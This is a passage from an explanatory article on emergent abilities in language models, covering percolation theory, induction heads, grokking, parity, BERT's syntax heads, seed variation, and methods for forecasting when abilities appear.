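The model had three tasks. It wrote a sentence from scratch (free generation) in 80 percent of the training examples, put scrambled words back in order in 10 percent, and wrote a sentence containing specified words (conditional generation) in the remaining 10 percent. Unscrambling words is one of the tasks on which large language models had seemed to improve suddenly.

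The experiment increased the amount of training data rather than the size of the model, which had only two layers. The model was trained on 128 new sentences at each step, for up to 100,000 steps, and sentences were rarely repeated.

### A three-part definition

Lubana and colleagues call an ability emergent if three things happen as a model or its training grows:

- Performance improves nonlinearly on a task that needs the ability.
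- Several tasks improve in this way at the same time.
- The model learns a structure behind the data that helps with the ability, and the two advance together.

The third condition goes beyond Wei and colleagues' definition and is closer to what Krakauer and colleagues wanted, but the evidence for it can come from the model's behaviour. Lubana and colleagues' order parameters are the share of the model's sentences that are grammatical and the share whose words suit each other, both of which can be measured without looking inside the network.

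### Three phases of learning

After about 100 steps, the model began to write grammatical sentences. It was still poor at unscrambling and conditional generation, though it was starting to put more of the scrambled words in the right place.

At about 1,000 steps, just as its grammar first reached its best level, the model learned which subjects, verbs and objects go together, and its score for this rose from almost zero to perfect. The loss fell suddenly on all three tasks, most clearly in free generation. Shortly afterwards, scores for unscrambling and conditional generation rose sharply. Most of the gain came from relative sentences, which the model could handle without knowing which properties suit which entities. On properties it still scored only slightly above the 10 percent expected from guessing among ten classes.

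The property score began to climb at around 10,000 steps and reached 30 to 35 percent. Scores on the other two tasks rose after a short delay, and their losses dropped slightly. The climb was roughly proportional to the logarithm of the number of steps, so each doubling of the training data added about the same amount to the score.

These changes also appeared in the losses and in scores that gave partial credit, so exact-match scoring can't explain them. Lubana and colleagues had objected that edit distance ignores which digit of a sum is wrong, so they used many measures suited to the structure of the language. The total loss looked smoother than the losses on individual tasks, probably because it averages over them.

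The researchers concluded that in the last phase the model was inferring pairs it had never seen, because they estimated that memory alone would give a property score of 15 to 20 percent. But in free generation the model produces its own pairs, so it could score higher by keeping to the ones it had memorised. A test on sentences the researchers chose gives better evidence. The model assigned valid pairs from the whole class, most of them absent from its training data, almost as high a probability as pairs from its training data. It assigned a much lower probability to sentences with unsuitable words. However, this test averaged over descriptive and relative sentences, so it doesn't show how well the model had learned properties alone.

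### From seen pairs to unseen ones

To explain the last phase, Lubana and colleagues treat the training data as a network. Entities and properties are the nodes, and each pair that the model has been trained on is a link. Suppose those pairs are "man" with "walk", "man" with "stoic", "lawyer" with "walk", and "telephone" with "ring". "Lawyer" and "stoic" are not paired, but a path of three links connects them through "walk" and "man". No path connects "lawyer" to "ring".

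They write the seen pairs as a table D, with a row for each entity, a column for each property and a 1 for each pair. The table

T(n) = (D Dᵀ)ⁿ D

then gives the number of routes of 2n + 1 links between each entity and each property, where Dᵀ is D with its rows and columns exchanged. For the lawyer and "stoic", the entry is 0 when n = 0 and 1 when n = 1. For the lawyer and "ring", it is 0 for every n. The theory assumes that the model can infer any pair with a path between its members, however long the path.

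A search through the network shows where the threshold lies. Let E be the number of entities, K the number of properties and p the share of all possible pairs that the model has seen. Each property leads on average to about pE entities, and each entity to about pK properties. A step in both directions therefore multiplies the search by p²EK, and a giant cluster forms when this exceeds 1. At that point the number of seen pairs, pEK, is

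√(E × K)

For 900 entities and 18,000 properties, the threshold is about 4,000 of the 16.2 million possible pairs. Dividing the language into ten classes doesn't change the total, because each class then needs about 400 pairs.

If every training step adds about the same number of pairs, the number of steps before the model starts to infer new ones should also be proportional to √(E × K). Four times as many properties should only double the number of steps, because there are four times as many possible pairs but the model has to see only half as large a share of them.

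### Half of the prediction holds

Lubana and colleagues tested the prediction by training models on languages with 14,800 to 38,800 properties. They plotted each score against the number of training steps divided by a power of K, and looked for the power that made the turning points line up. The last column shows how much more training a model would need to reach the turning point in the largest language than in the smallest.

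| Measure | Power of K | Increase in the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Properties suit entities in free generation | 0.5 | 1.6 times |
| Unscrambling descriptive sentences, 900 entities | 1.5 | 4.2 times |
| Unscrambling descriptive sentences, 1,800 entities | About 2 | 6.9 times |

The property score followed the predicted power of 0.5, including with 1,800 entities or with two classes instead of ten. As expected, learning of grammar and relative sentences did not depend on the number of properties.

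Unscrambling did not follow the prediction. A separate method, fitting two straight lines to each curve and finding where they met, gave a power of 1.4, close to the 1.5 in the table. Lubana and colleagues have no explanation for the mismatch with the prediction, but they suspect that the model also has to learn how to unscramble, and that this takes longer in a more complex language.

During unscrambling, the researchers also measured how highly the model ranked the right property among all the properties. The turning points of this measure lined up approximately at a power of 0.5. The model may therefore learn on the predicted schedule which pairs are valid, and learn later to use that knowledge in the task. If so, percolation predicts when the model learns the valid pairs but not when its task score rises, and someone forecasting a new ability would want to know the latter.

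Even the successful part of the test is limited. The number of properties varied by a factor of only 2.6, and the researchers judged the alignment of the curves by eye. For the probability the model gave to a valid property, any power between 0.5 and 1 was plausible, although 0.5 aligned the turning points better. The researchers used the models with 1,800 entities to measure the effect of properties again, but did not use them to check whether doubling the number of entities lengthens the wait by the predicted 41 percent.

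### Seen links and learned links

The theory predicts only how the wait grows, and the wait's actual length is hard to reconcile with it. About a quarter of the sentences are descriptive, so each step includes roughly 32 pairs. Training therefore covers 4,000 pairs within about 130 steps, when the model is only beginning to learn grammar. By step 1,000, the giant clusters contain about four fifths of the properties, but the property score doesn't start to climb until around step 10,000.

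One possible reason is that a pair counts as a link only once the model has learned it, which takes repetition. Lubana and colleagues assume four repetitions when they estimate what memory alone could achieve. With that assumption, a rough calculation puts the threshold at about 7,000 steps, much closer to the observed one. But this correction, the simplest one for the timing, loses the successful prediction that quadrupling the number of properties doubles the wait. The wait would more than triple instead.

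The delay could have a different cause. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) describes a similar plateau before models learn facts about individuals, and attributes it to the time the models take to develop circuits for recalling such facts.

*Percolation of Data Constraints and Reorganization of Boolean Function States* (2026) separates the effect of new links from that of repetition for parity (whether a string has an odd or even number of ones). Each training example links the first part of a string to the second, so a new example adds a link and a duplicate doesn't. New examples and duplicates changed what the models computed in different ways, but the difference didn't grow steadily with the number of examples.

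### A kink in theory

The theory predicts a kink in the size of the largest cluster, as in an ordinary random network, and an even gentler rise in the share of pairs the model could infer.

In the published version, Lubana and colleagues (2025) changed the definition's wording from "nonlinear" improvement to "discontinuous" improvement. The same version calls the percolation transition second-order, which means continuous, so the definition, read strictly, would exclude the ability that the theory explains. The earlier word, "nonlinear", is too broad, since any curve that bends would qualify.

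The property score stays flat and then climbs steadily, which is roughly a kink. The sharper rise at 1,000 steps looks more like a jump, but the percolation theory doesn't cover it.

### Tests on larger models

Lubana and colleagues left tests on natural language to future work. An overlapping team, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*), made the closest attempt to apply percolation to a large model. They used Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta already trained on ordinary text. They placed unrelated words such as "apple" and "bird" on a grid, made a list by repeatedly moving at random from one word to a neighbouring one, and gave the list to the model. The model had to continue it with a neighbour of the last word.

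The experiment varied the length of the list. As the list grew, accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster, and this kink came at a longer length for larger grids. The model's internal representations of the words also came to resemble the grid. Park and colleagues suggest that the kink marks the point where the links in the list join into a large cluster, but they call the analogy to percolation "still loose". Their grids were small, and a proper test would need grid sizes that differ at least a hundredfold.

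A simpler mechanism might produce the same result. Andy Arditi argued in 2026 that the model needs only induction heads, components that find earlier appearances of the current word and copy what came next. In *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026), Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues mixed lists from a grid and a ring of the same words and found both shapes in the model at once, in separate parts of its representation. They concluded that the model both copies and infers structure, but their evidence is mixed. In one test, transferring the model's internal state from one list to another made it favour links that were missing from the second list. But the first list could have contained those links, so the model may have copied them from there.

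A model can learn a structure without being able to use it. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) found that models often can't flexibly apply representations they learn in context. Facts learned in training pose a similar problem. According to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), models may learn how A relates to B and B to C without learning how A relates to C. To address this, the paper's method generates extra training text that states the missing relations. Percolation theory assumes that the model can follow paths like the one from A through B to C by itself.

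A threshold in training data can also arise without missing links. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text plus a small share of sentences comparing, for example, the areas of two countries. As training progressed, a model asked whether France or Brazil is larger typically chose first the country it had seen more often, then the one in a particular position in the question, and finally the larger one.

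| Share of comparison sentences | When correct comparison appeared |
|---|---|
| 0% | Never |
| 0.01% | Never |
| 0.1% | After about 2,500 steps |
| 1% | Within 1,000 steps |

Chan and colleagues infer that below a critical share of comparison sentences, learning the task reduces the loss too little to displace the shortcuts. The tested shares are ten times apart, so the change between them could be gradual. Percolation is an unlikely explanation, because a giant cluster starts to form after about 108 random links among about 215 countries, and even the 0.01 percent mixture would contain several thousand comparisons.

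The same order of phases appeared in OLMo-2 models with up to 32 billion parameters, trained on natural text without added comparisons, although some phases were missing for some tasks and sizes. This is good evidence that phases like those in small experiments occur in large models. It doesn't test the square-root prediction, since that would require varying the number of entities or properties in the training text.

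Other researchers use percolation to explain why large models improve smoothly. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* represents natural data as clusters from a percolation process and derives a smooth power law for how error falls as models or datasets grow. In one version, the data consist of many separate subtasks whose sizes follow a power law. A model could then learn each subtask abruptly while its average error falls smoothly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the same point about models of learning in which each skill is either present or absent.

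## Abrupt learning within a single training run

Comparing the models in a family such as GPT-3 shows which finished models have an ability, but not how they gained it. Within a single training run, the network's size stays fixed and the control variable is the amount of training. Researchers can save copies of the network, called checkpoints, as often as they like and look inside each one to see what changed before the scores did. They can also alter the training to test whether the ability still appears. The phases of learning in the artificial-language experiment came from a single training run.

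### Induction heads

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) followed 34 transformers through training to study in-context learning, a model's ability to use the earlier part of a text to predict the later part. Much of this ability seems to come from induction heads, which continue repeated patterns.

An attention head is a component that selects, for each token, which earlier tokens to take information from. An induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer. Suppose the text so far is "Mrs Dursley met Mrs", and each word is one token. The two heads predict the next word as follows:

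1. The earlier head adds to each token a record of the one before it, so "Dursley" now carries the information that it came after "Mrs".
2. The current token is "Mrs", so the induction head looks for a token that came after an earlier "Mrs", and finds "Dursley".
3. The induction head raises the probability that the next word is "Dursley".

The rule works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. A standard transformer with one layer can't apply it, because step 2 needs the result of step 1.

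Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a text with the loss at the 50th. Early in training, the loss at the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15, so the extra text typically raised the probability of the right token by at most 16 percent. Between 2.5 billion and 5 billion tokens of training, the difference grew to about 0.4, which corresponds to a 49 percent increase in probability. It stayed there for the rest of training, in models of many sizes. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the loss on all tokens briefly fell faster, leaving a visible bump in an otherwise smooth curve. Loss is a continuous metric, so exact-match scoring can't explain the change.

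Some predictions got worse. In the opening of the first Harry Potter book, the models became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before, although they became better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times. Children make a similar error when they apply the regular past-tense ending to "go" and say "goed".

The researchers tested whether induction heads cause the improvement in two ways. First, they changed the network's design so that a head could match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models, which otherwise barely learn in context, then developed the ability, and deeper models developed it sooner. Second, they removed heads from small trained models. In the simplest models, which have only attention layers, almost all in-context learning depended on induction heads.

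The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues had only about 15 checkpoints for them and didn't remove any heads. They also suggest that the change could have another cause. A model may first learn to combine its layers at this point, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at once. The change takes up only 1 or 2 percent of a large model's training, but the amount of text the model has been trained on doubles in that time.

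### Grokking

A network can also memorise its training examples and learn the general rule much later. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, reported this in small transformers that learned tasks such as modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 5 is 3. One network was trained on half of all possible examples of division on a 97-hour clock. It got nearly all of the training half right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it was still close to chance after 100,000 steps but almost perfect after about a million.

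A logarithmic time axis makes this rise look more sudden than it was, because it puts 100,000 and a million steps close together. The rise may have taken up most of the run.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what such a network learns. They trained one-layer transformers to add numbers on a 113-hour clock, using about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible sums. The network represents each number as a position on a circle, so that adding b to a becomes a rotation. It does this with the formula

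cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and a similar one for sines. It then gives each possible answer c a score, which is roughly the sum of five waves:

Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

For the right answer, every cosine is 1, so the five waves add up to 5 if they have equal weight. For an answer that is off by one, they largely cancel and add up to about −2. A single wave with k = 1 would give 1 for the right answer and 0.998 for the other, which are hard to tell apart.

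Waves of this form account for 95 percent of the variation in the network's outputs. When the researchers kept only the five key frequencies in the outputs, the loss fell by 70 percent.

Nanda and colleagues knew the finished algorithm, so they looked for it in earlier checkpoints, using two measures. Restricted loss is the loss when the researchers keep only the five key frequencies, so it falls as the algorithm forms. Excluded loss is the loss on the training examples when they remove those frequencies, so it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

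| Phase | Epochs (passes through the training data) | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | High | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The network learned most of the algorithm before its test results improved. Test loss dropped suddenly when the network shed the memorised answers, which had been interfering with the algorithm on new sums.

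Weight decay drives this process. This common training technique shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, which favours solutions with small parameters. One formula for all the sums needs smaller parameters than thousands of memorised answers. The same trade-off could lead a child to use the -ed rule.

The trade-off suggests that a network with too few examples will tend to memorise them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how AI models work internally, notes that this account correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network that has learned the rule goes back to memorising when it is trained further on a smaller set of examples.

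The long delay also depends on data being scarce. On one of Power and colleagues' tasks, taking away one percentage point of the data lengthened the delay by 40 to 50 percent. At that rate, taking away five would lengthen it five- to eightfold. Nanda and colleagues found that with plenty of data, the delay disappears and training and test loss fall together, though both still fall sharply after a while.

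*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that networks with different designs or training settings learn different circuits for the same sums. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the choice of waves to a "lottery ticket" mechanism, in which features win out because of a lucky random start. *Omnigrok* (2022) found grokking with images, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was weaker and needed an unusual set-up. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative results hold for large language models, whose training differs in the amount of data, the weight decay and how often the model sees each example.

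### Hidden progress on parity

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, studied a task on which partial knowledge does not improve accuracy. The network receives a string of, say, 50 random bits and must predict whether three particular positions contain an odd or even number of ones, without being told which positions. There are 19,600 possible sets of three, and a guess based on two correct positions and one wrong one is no better than chance.

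Many kinds of network nevertheless learned the task. Their error typically stayed near 50 percent for a long time and then fell quickly to zero. The timing suggests that this was not a random search that eventually got lucky, though it looks like one. In a random search of this kind, success is most likely at the very start, yet no network succeeded unusually early in a million runs. The time to success also depended mainly on the network's starting parameters, and much less on which examples it saw.

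The researchers found that each training step affects the relevant positions slightly differently from the other positions, and that these small differences accumulate. The largest change in any parameter since the start of training grew steadily while the error barely changed.

They proved this for an idealised network. It divides the bits into three groups with one relevant bit in each, calculates a weighted sum for each group, and multiplies the three sums. The push on each relevant weight is then the product of the other two. If all the weights start at 1, the relevant ones follow

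dw/dt = w²

and the irrelevant ones stay at 1. This is the equation for inventions that combine in pairs, apart from a constant. Its solution is w = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at t = 1. The table gives a rough calculation for groups of 10,000 bits.

| Share of training time elapsed | Weight on each relevant bit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 50% |
| 50% | 2 | 50% |
| 90% | 10 | 50% |
| 97% | 33 | 49% |
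| 99% | 100 | 34% |
| 99.5% | 200 | 7% |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | Almost 0% |

At the halfway point, the weight has doubled and the error still rounds to 50 percent. Barak and colleagues proved that as the strings get longer, the share of training such a network spends with an error of at least 49 percent approaches 100 percent. Relative to the length of the run, the drop in error therefore approaches a true jump, even though the weight passes through every intermediate value.

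### A structure for syntax

The modular arithmetic and parity networks learned artificial tasks, but Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, found a similar sequence in BERT, a language model that learns by filling in hidden words in ordinary English text. Some of BERT's attention heads come to specialise in grammatical relations. For example, when the hidden word is "nests" in the phrase "builds ugly nests", one head might draw on the verb "builds" and another on the adjective "ugly".

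This structure appeared abruptly, at a similar point in runs with three different seeds. The loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, and the specialised heads formed at the start of the drop. Scores then began to rise on a grammar test, in which the model must give a correct sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical incorrect one. Both changes remained when the researchers used continuous metrics.

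To find out whether the model needs the structure, Chen and colleagues added a penalty or reward to the training that suppressed or encouraged it. These are the results after 100,000 steps:

| Treatment of the structure | Loss | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% |

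Suppressing the structure throughout training prevented the rise in grammar scores. The suppressed model still scored well above the 50 percent expected from guessing, so only part of grammar depends on the structure. Encouraging the structure throughout training didn't improve the grammar score and made the model much worse at predicting words in general.

The effect of temporary suppression depended on when it ended. After a brief suppression, the structure formed sooner and more strongly than usual, and the model gained a small advantage that faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues think the suppression let the model learn a competing strategy, which caused its own drop in loss at about 6,000 steps. If suppression lasted well beyond that point, the structure's sudden rise did not occur. Lifting the penalty while the model was partway through learning the competing strategy gave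 the worst results on every measure.

The final network therefore depended on the order of events, even when the rest of training followed the same rules. This dependence is stronger evidence that the network's organisation changed than a sudden rise in scores would be.

### Breakthroughs that an average conceals

The bump from induction heads and the drop in BERT's loss are unusual, because most of a typical loss curve is smooth. But the loss is an average, so a smooth curve can hide abrupt changes that happen at different times. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra, 2025) looks for such changes without knowing in advance which skills to test.

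A method called POLCA tracks the loss on each token separately and splits each movement of the parameters into perpendicular directions. For every token and direction, it estimates how much the movement changed the loss, which is roughly the slope of the loss in that direction times the distance moved, with a correction for curvature. It then groups tokens whose losses changed at similar times along the same direction.

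They first tried it on a small transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Carrying a one from the previous column is a skill that helps with many different sums. When they grouped tokens by their ordinary loss curves, at most 51 percent of the tokens in any group involved a carry, which is not much better than chance, since about half of all additions of random digits produce a carry. With POLCA, the best group was 97 percent carries. More than a third of the POLCA groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had already levelled off, while none of the groups based on ordinary loss did.

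Kangaslahti and colleagues then applied the method to a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They found groups of tokens with a common grammatical role, such as "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. For some pairs of groups, movement along one direction improved predictions for one group and worsened them for the other.

The method could find an abrupt change along one direction while changes along other directions partly cancel it, so that the model's predictions for those tokens improve smoothly. The loss curves of the groups were smoother than their POLCA curves. A hidden breakthrough is therefore good evidence that something specific changed in the network, but weaker evidence that the model suddenly gained an ability. The models were small, and the researchers say that larger ones would need a way to choose the directions with less computation.

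Other recent studies have reported phase changes using their own measures. In *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, Hong and Hong (2025) trained a model with 3.6 million parameters to predict Shakespeare one letter at a time. Around epochs 230 to 250, the statistics of its output changed abruptly, and the average length of the real words it produced rose from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters, but the loss curve showed nothing unusual. They argue that their measures avoid the problem with exact match because they are continuous. But by default their model always produced the most probable next letter. If the probability of "u" after "yo" rises slightly above that of every other letter, the output switches from "yo" to "you" even though the model has hardly changed. The smooth loss curve is at least as consistent with this explanation as with a phase transition.

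Song, Li and colleagues (2026) studied larger models in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*. At each layer, they measured how far the representations of one document's words were from those of other documents, and in how many directions the document's representations varied. In untrained networks, a document's representations mostly either collapsed together or spread out like noise as they passed through the layers. In eight trained models from five families, both measures settled in the same small region.

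Song and colleagues then followed one model, Pythia-1.4B, through its training. Early on, the layers didn't draw the measures towards this region, but later they did. The researchers interpret this as a phase transition. However, whether the measures are drawn in or drift away depends on whether certain quantities are negative or positive. These quantities can pass smoothly through zero, so the switch may be no more abrupt than the one in Napoleon's cavalry example.

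### Abrupt behaviour and gradual mechanisms

In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory), Barak compares hidden progress to learning to jump a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher, but the share that clear the hurdle rises sharply. The analogy suits parity well, where the height of the jump corresponds to the weight on the relevant bits.

Counting wrong digits instead of wrong answers was enough to make the curve for GPT-3's arithmetic scores smooth. In grokking and parity, however, the test loss is already a continuous metric, and it still plateaus and then falls suddenly. Researchers had to measure something inside the network to find the smooth progress.

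One reason for the plateau is that parts of a mechanism may be useful only in combination, as with the two heads that continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a network's output is the product of two weights, both start equal, and the right value is 1. Under the usual training rule, the product s follows

ds/dt = 2s(1 − s)

which is an S-curve. If s starts at one millionth, the network takes as long to get from there to 1 percent as from 1 to 99 percent. A smaller start makes the plateau longer but the rise no steeper. This is only a steep curve, unlike the parity result, where longer strings bring the error closer to a jump.

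An abrupt change can also result from several gradual ones. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes small transformers whose loss suddenly fell almost to zero as induction heads formed. According to Barez and colleagues, many heads in such networks gradually develop induction behaviour, and their combined effect produces the sharp change.

But the mechanism can also appear abruptly, as BERT's internal structure did before its grammar scores rose. Hong and Hong also describe a theory of grokking by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel in which memorising and generalising are two competing stable states, and the network jumps from one to the other. The theory applies to simplified two-layer networks, but it shows that smooth training rules can produce an abrupt change in organisation.

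Individual parameters nearly always change gradually, because each training step moves them only slightly. So the claim that a mechanism forms gradually is informative only if someone can identify the growing structure and measure it. Nanda and colleagues could do this for modular addition because they had already worked out the algorithm the trained network uses.

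## Random seeds and the forecasting of new abilities

Training a language model is expensive, so researchers usually train only one model of each size. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues trained up to 250 small transformers of each size, changing only the random seed. On several tasks the models fell into two clusters, those that had learned the ability and those that hadn't, with few in between.

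### The same model with different seeds

| Task | Models | Seeds for each setting |
|---|---|---|
| Adding longer numbers than in training | Transformers with 1 to 12 layers | 200 |
| Counting in longer sequences than in training | Transformers with 1 to 8 layers | 250 |
| Turning statements into questions | Transformers with 3 to 6 layers | 80 |
| MMLU exam questions | Qwen2.5, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters | 80, or 20 for some runs of the larger model |

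In the addition task, the models were trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and tested on 40-digit ones. Highly successful runs first appeared at three layers in one series of models and at two attention heads per layer in another. As the models grew further, the share of runs scoring above 20 percent rose gradually, as did those runs' average score. The most common score, however, jumped from near zero to a high value.

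The question task uses sentences with an embedded clause, such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." English speakers turn this into a question by moving "does" to the front. A simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary verb, produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" The training questions fit both rules, so the researchers tested the models on sentences where the rules give different answers. Most six-layer models scored 100 percent, but some scored zero because they had learned the simpler rule. Three-layer models clustered around 70 percent, so they followed neither rule consistently.

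Training a larger model 80 times from scratch would have cost too much, so for the exam questions the researchers took a finished Qwen2.5 model, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5 percent of the mixture, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10 percent, they split into one group near zero and another at or above 25 percent, the score for guessing among four options. When exam questions made up more than 20 percent of the mixture, all the smaller models scored around 25 percent or better. With the larger model, every run already reached that level at 10 percent.

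A score near zero is worse than guessing, which means the model doesn't answer in the multiple-choice format. The two groups therefore differ mainly in whether they learned the format, which is a smaller achievement than learning the subjects.

The clusters remained when the researchers used continuous metrics. For addition, they used the highest loss on any single token of the answer, since an average over all the digits could hide one bad mistake. The models' overall training loss, however, formed a single smooth cluster, so it did not show the split.

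### One run per size, or many

The same gradual change can look like a jump or a smooth rise. Suppose, for example, that a failed run always scores 0 percent, a successful run always scores 90 percent, and the chance of success rises steadily over five model sizes.

| Size | Chance of success | One possible series of single runs | Average of many runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0% | 9% |
| 2 | 30% | 0% | 27% |
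| 3 | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| 4 | 70% | 90% | 63% |
| 5 | 90% | 90% | 81% |

A researcher who trains one model of each size sees a jump in scores between sizes 2 and 3, but another who repeats the runs may well find the jump between different sizes. With these odds, 57 percent of series with one model of each size have one clean jump, and nearly all the others contain at least one drop as the models get larger. Averaging the scores of hundreds of models of each size shows a steady rise, although no individual model scores 45 percent.

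Zhao and colleagues found both sudden and gradual improvement in their data. In the counting task, the scores for one seed jumped at a particular size, while those for another rose almost in a straight line. The same seed gives networks of different sizes unrelated starting parameters, so using it at every size doesn't make the runs comparable.

### A real jump at no fixed size

These results weaken both sides of the dispute over emergent abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a strict scoring rule can make smooth improvement look abrupt, but here the individual models differ in kind, and a continuous metric still separates them. However, when only one model is trained at each size, the size at which performance jumps isn't necessarily the smallest at which a model can learn the ability. In the example, even the smallest model has a one in ten chance of learning it.

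There may still be a true threshold at a much smaller size, below which the chance of success is zero. Single-layer models, however wide, never learned to count in sequences longer than those they were trained on, although they were almost perfect at the training length. It is harder to judge how abruptly the chance of success rises from zero, because layers can only be added whole, and going from one attention head to two doubles the width.

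The odds of success can also fall as models grow. When the researchers widened four-layer models in the counting task, average accuracy fell and then rose again. The average fell only because a smaller share of runs succeeded, and the successful runs kept improving throughout. Someone who looked only at the average might conclude that wider models were worse at counting.

Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with more training. In explosive percolation, two apparent groups of networks turned out to be the same process observed before and after its transition. The researchers here trained the models until they had mastered their training examples, but in grokking, a model can learn the general rule long after that point.

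Nobody can afford to train a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) hundreds of times, so the odds of success at that scale are unknown. If large models also fall into two clusters, a forecast based on size should give those odds rather than an expected score. In the example, the expected score at size 4 is 63 percent, but no model of that size gets that score.

### Moving the onset by fine-tuning

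An early attempt to predict when an ability will appear used fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of one task. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found that fine-tuning makes an ability appear in less capable models than it otherwise would. They fine-tuned small models with varying amounts of data, fitted a curve to how far this shifted the point at which the ability appeared, and used the curve to estimate where that point would be without fine-tuning. In some cases, they correctly predicted whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability.

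A factor of four is small, since in three of the four examples from 2022 given earlier, the first successful model had between 9 and 40 times as many parameters as the largest one that failed. Snell and colleagues also chose four benchmarks, including MMLU and a set of maths word problems, on which larger open models were already known to succeed, so they were checking their method against known answers.

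They could not explain why the method works. Fine-tuning might speed up the formation of a new mechanism, or only bring out one the model already has. They expected it to help less with tasks that combine many skills, such as those given to AI agents.

### Precursors inside the network

A forecaster can also look for a part of the mechanism that forms early. For induction heads, that part is the earlier-layer head that links each token to the one before it. If this earlier-layer head forms first, its appearance is a warning that the model will soon be able to continue repeated patterns.

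Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language with repeated passages. The models differed only in their random seed. All of them learned to continue the repetitions, but the seed affected how long this took, which ranged from 5,650 to 7,400 steps.

Howe's rule raised an alarm once a first-layer head attended strongly enough to the previous token. The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, which was about 15 percent of the training time the models needed to learn it. Howe used 15 of the models to set a forecast window about 300 steps wide, and the ability appeared within this window in all of the other 15. A rule based on training loss predicted which models would learn first equally well, but it gave only 50 steps' notice.

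Howe also trained 15 models that could not gain the ability, because they had only one layer or their training text contained no repetition. None set off the alarm. With so few models, though, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 18 percent.

Howe then tried to make the rule fail by using a language in which attending to the previous token is useful for a different reason. The rule gave false alarms for all 10 models that could not gain the ability. Adding a second condition, an early sign of copying in the model's behaviour, removed the false alarms.

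The training settings also affected how long after the alarm the ability appeared. Halving the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the parameters, more than doubled the gap. The ratio of the alarm's step to the ability's step varied less. Across 80 runs, the alarm typically came 84 percent of the way to the step where the ability appeared, so an alarm at step 10,000 would suggest that the ability would appear at about step 11,900.

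In published checkpoints of three families of larger models, Pythia, OLMo and OLMo-2, the precursor appears before the ability, but the checkpoints are too far apart to test the timing properly. In OLMo-2, for example, the precursor was present after 1 billion tokens of training, and the ability had appeared by 21 billion. Each set-up also had only one run, so these checkpoints can't be used to test whether the method predicts differences between seeds.

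Howe tried a similar approach on grokking, where internal measures rise smoothly before test results improve. One forecaster predicted the improvement a median of 10,400 steps ahead, but it failed when the training was changed to control the size of the network's parameters, which suggests that it depended on a side effect of ordinary training.

The method also needs a known mechanism, which is a larger obstacle. Researchers had worked out how induction heads form years before Howe used them for a forecast. For most abilities of large models, nobody knows which internal structure to watch.

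### Fitted curves and proxy measures

Another approach is to fit a curve to the scores of many finished models, without considering the mechanism. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected results on six benchmarks for thousands of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-curve of score against training compute, with 98 percent of the models below it. They then tested the curves on models released in the next period, usually three months long.

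On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of 98 percent. This barely tests whether the curve is too high, because the error would be only 2 points even if every new model fell far below it. A second measure also penalises a curve for being too high. Averaged over all six benchmarks, the S-curve did only about a fifth better on this measure than a flat line that ignored compute.

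These tests also didn't include new models trained with more compute than those used to fit the curve. They show how well the curve predicts later models of similar size, but not whether it can predict an ability that only larger models have. While every model still scores near chance, S-curves with very different onsets fit the scores equally well.

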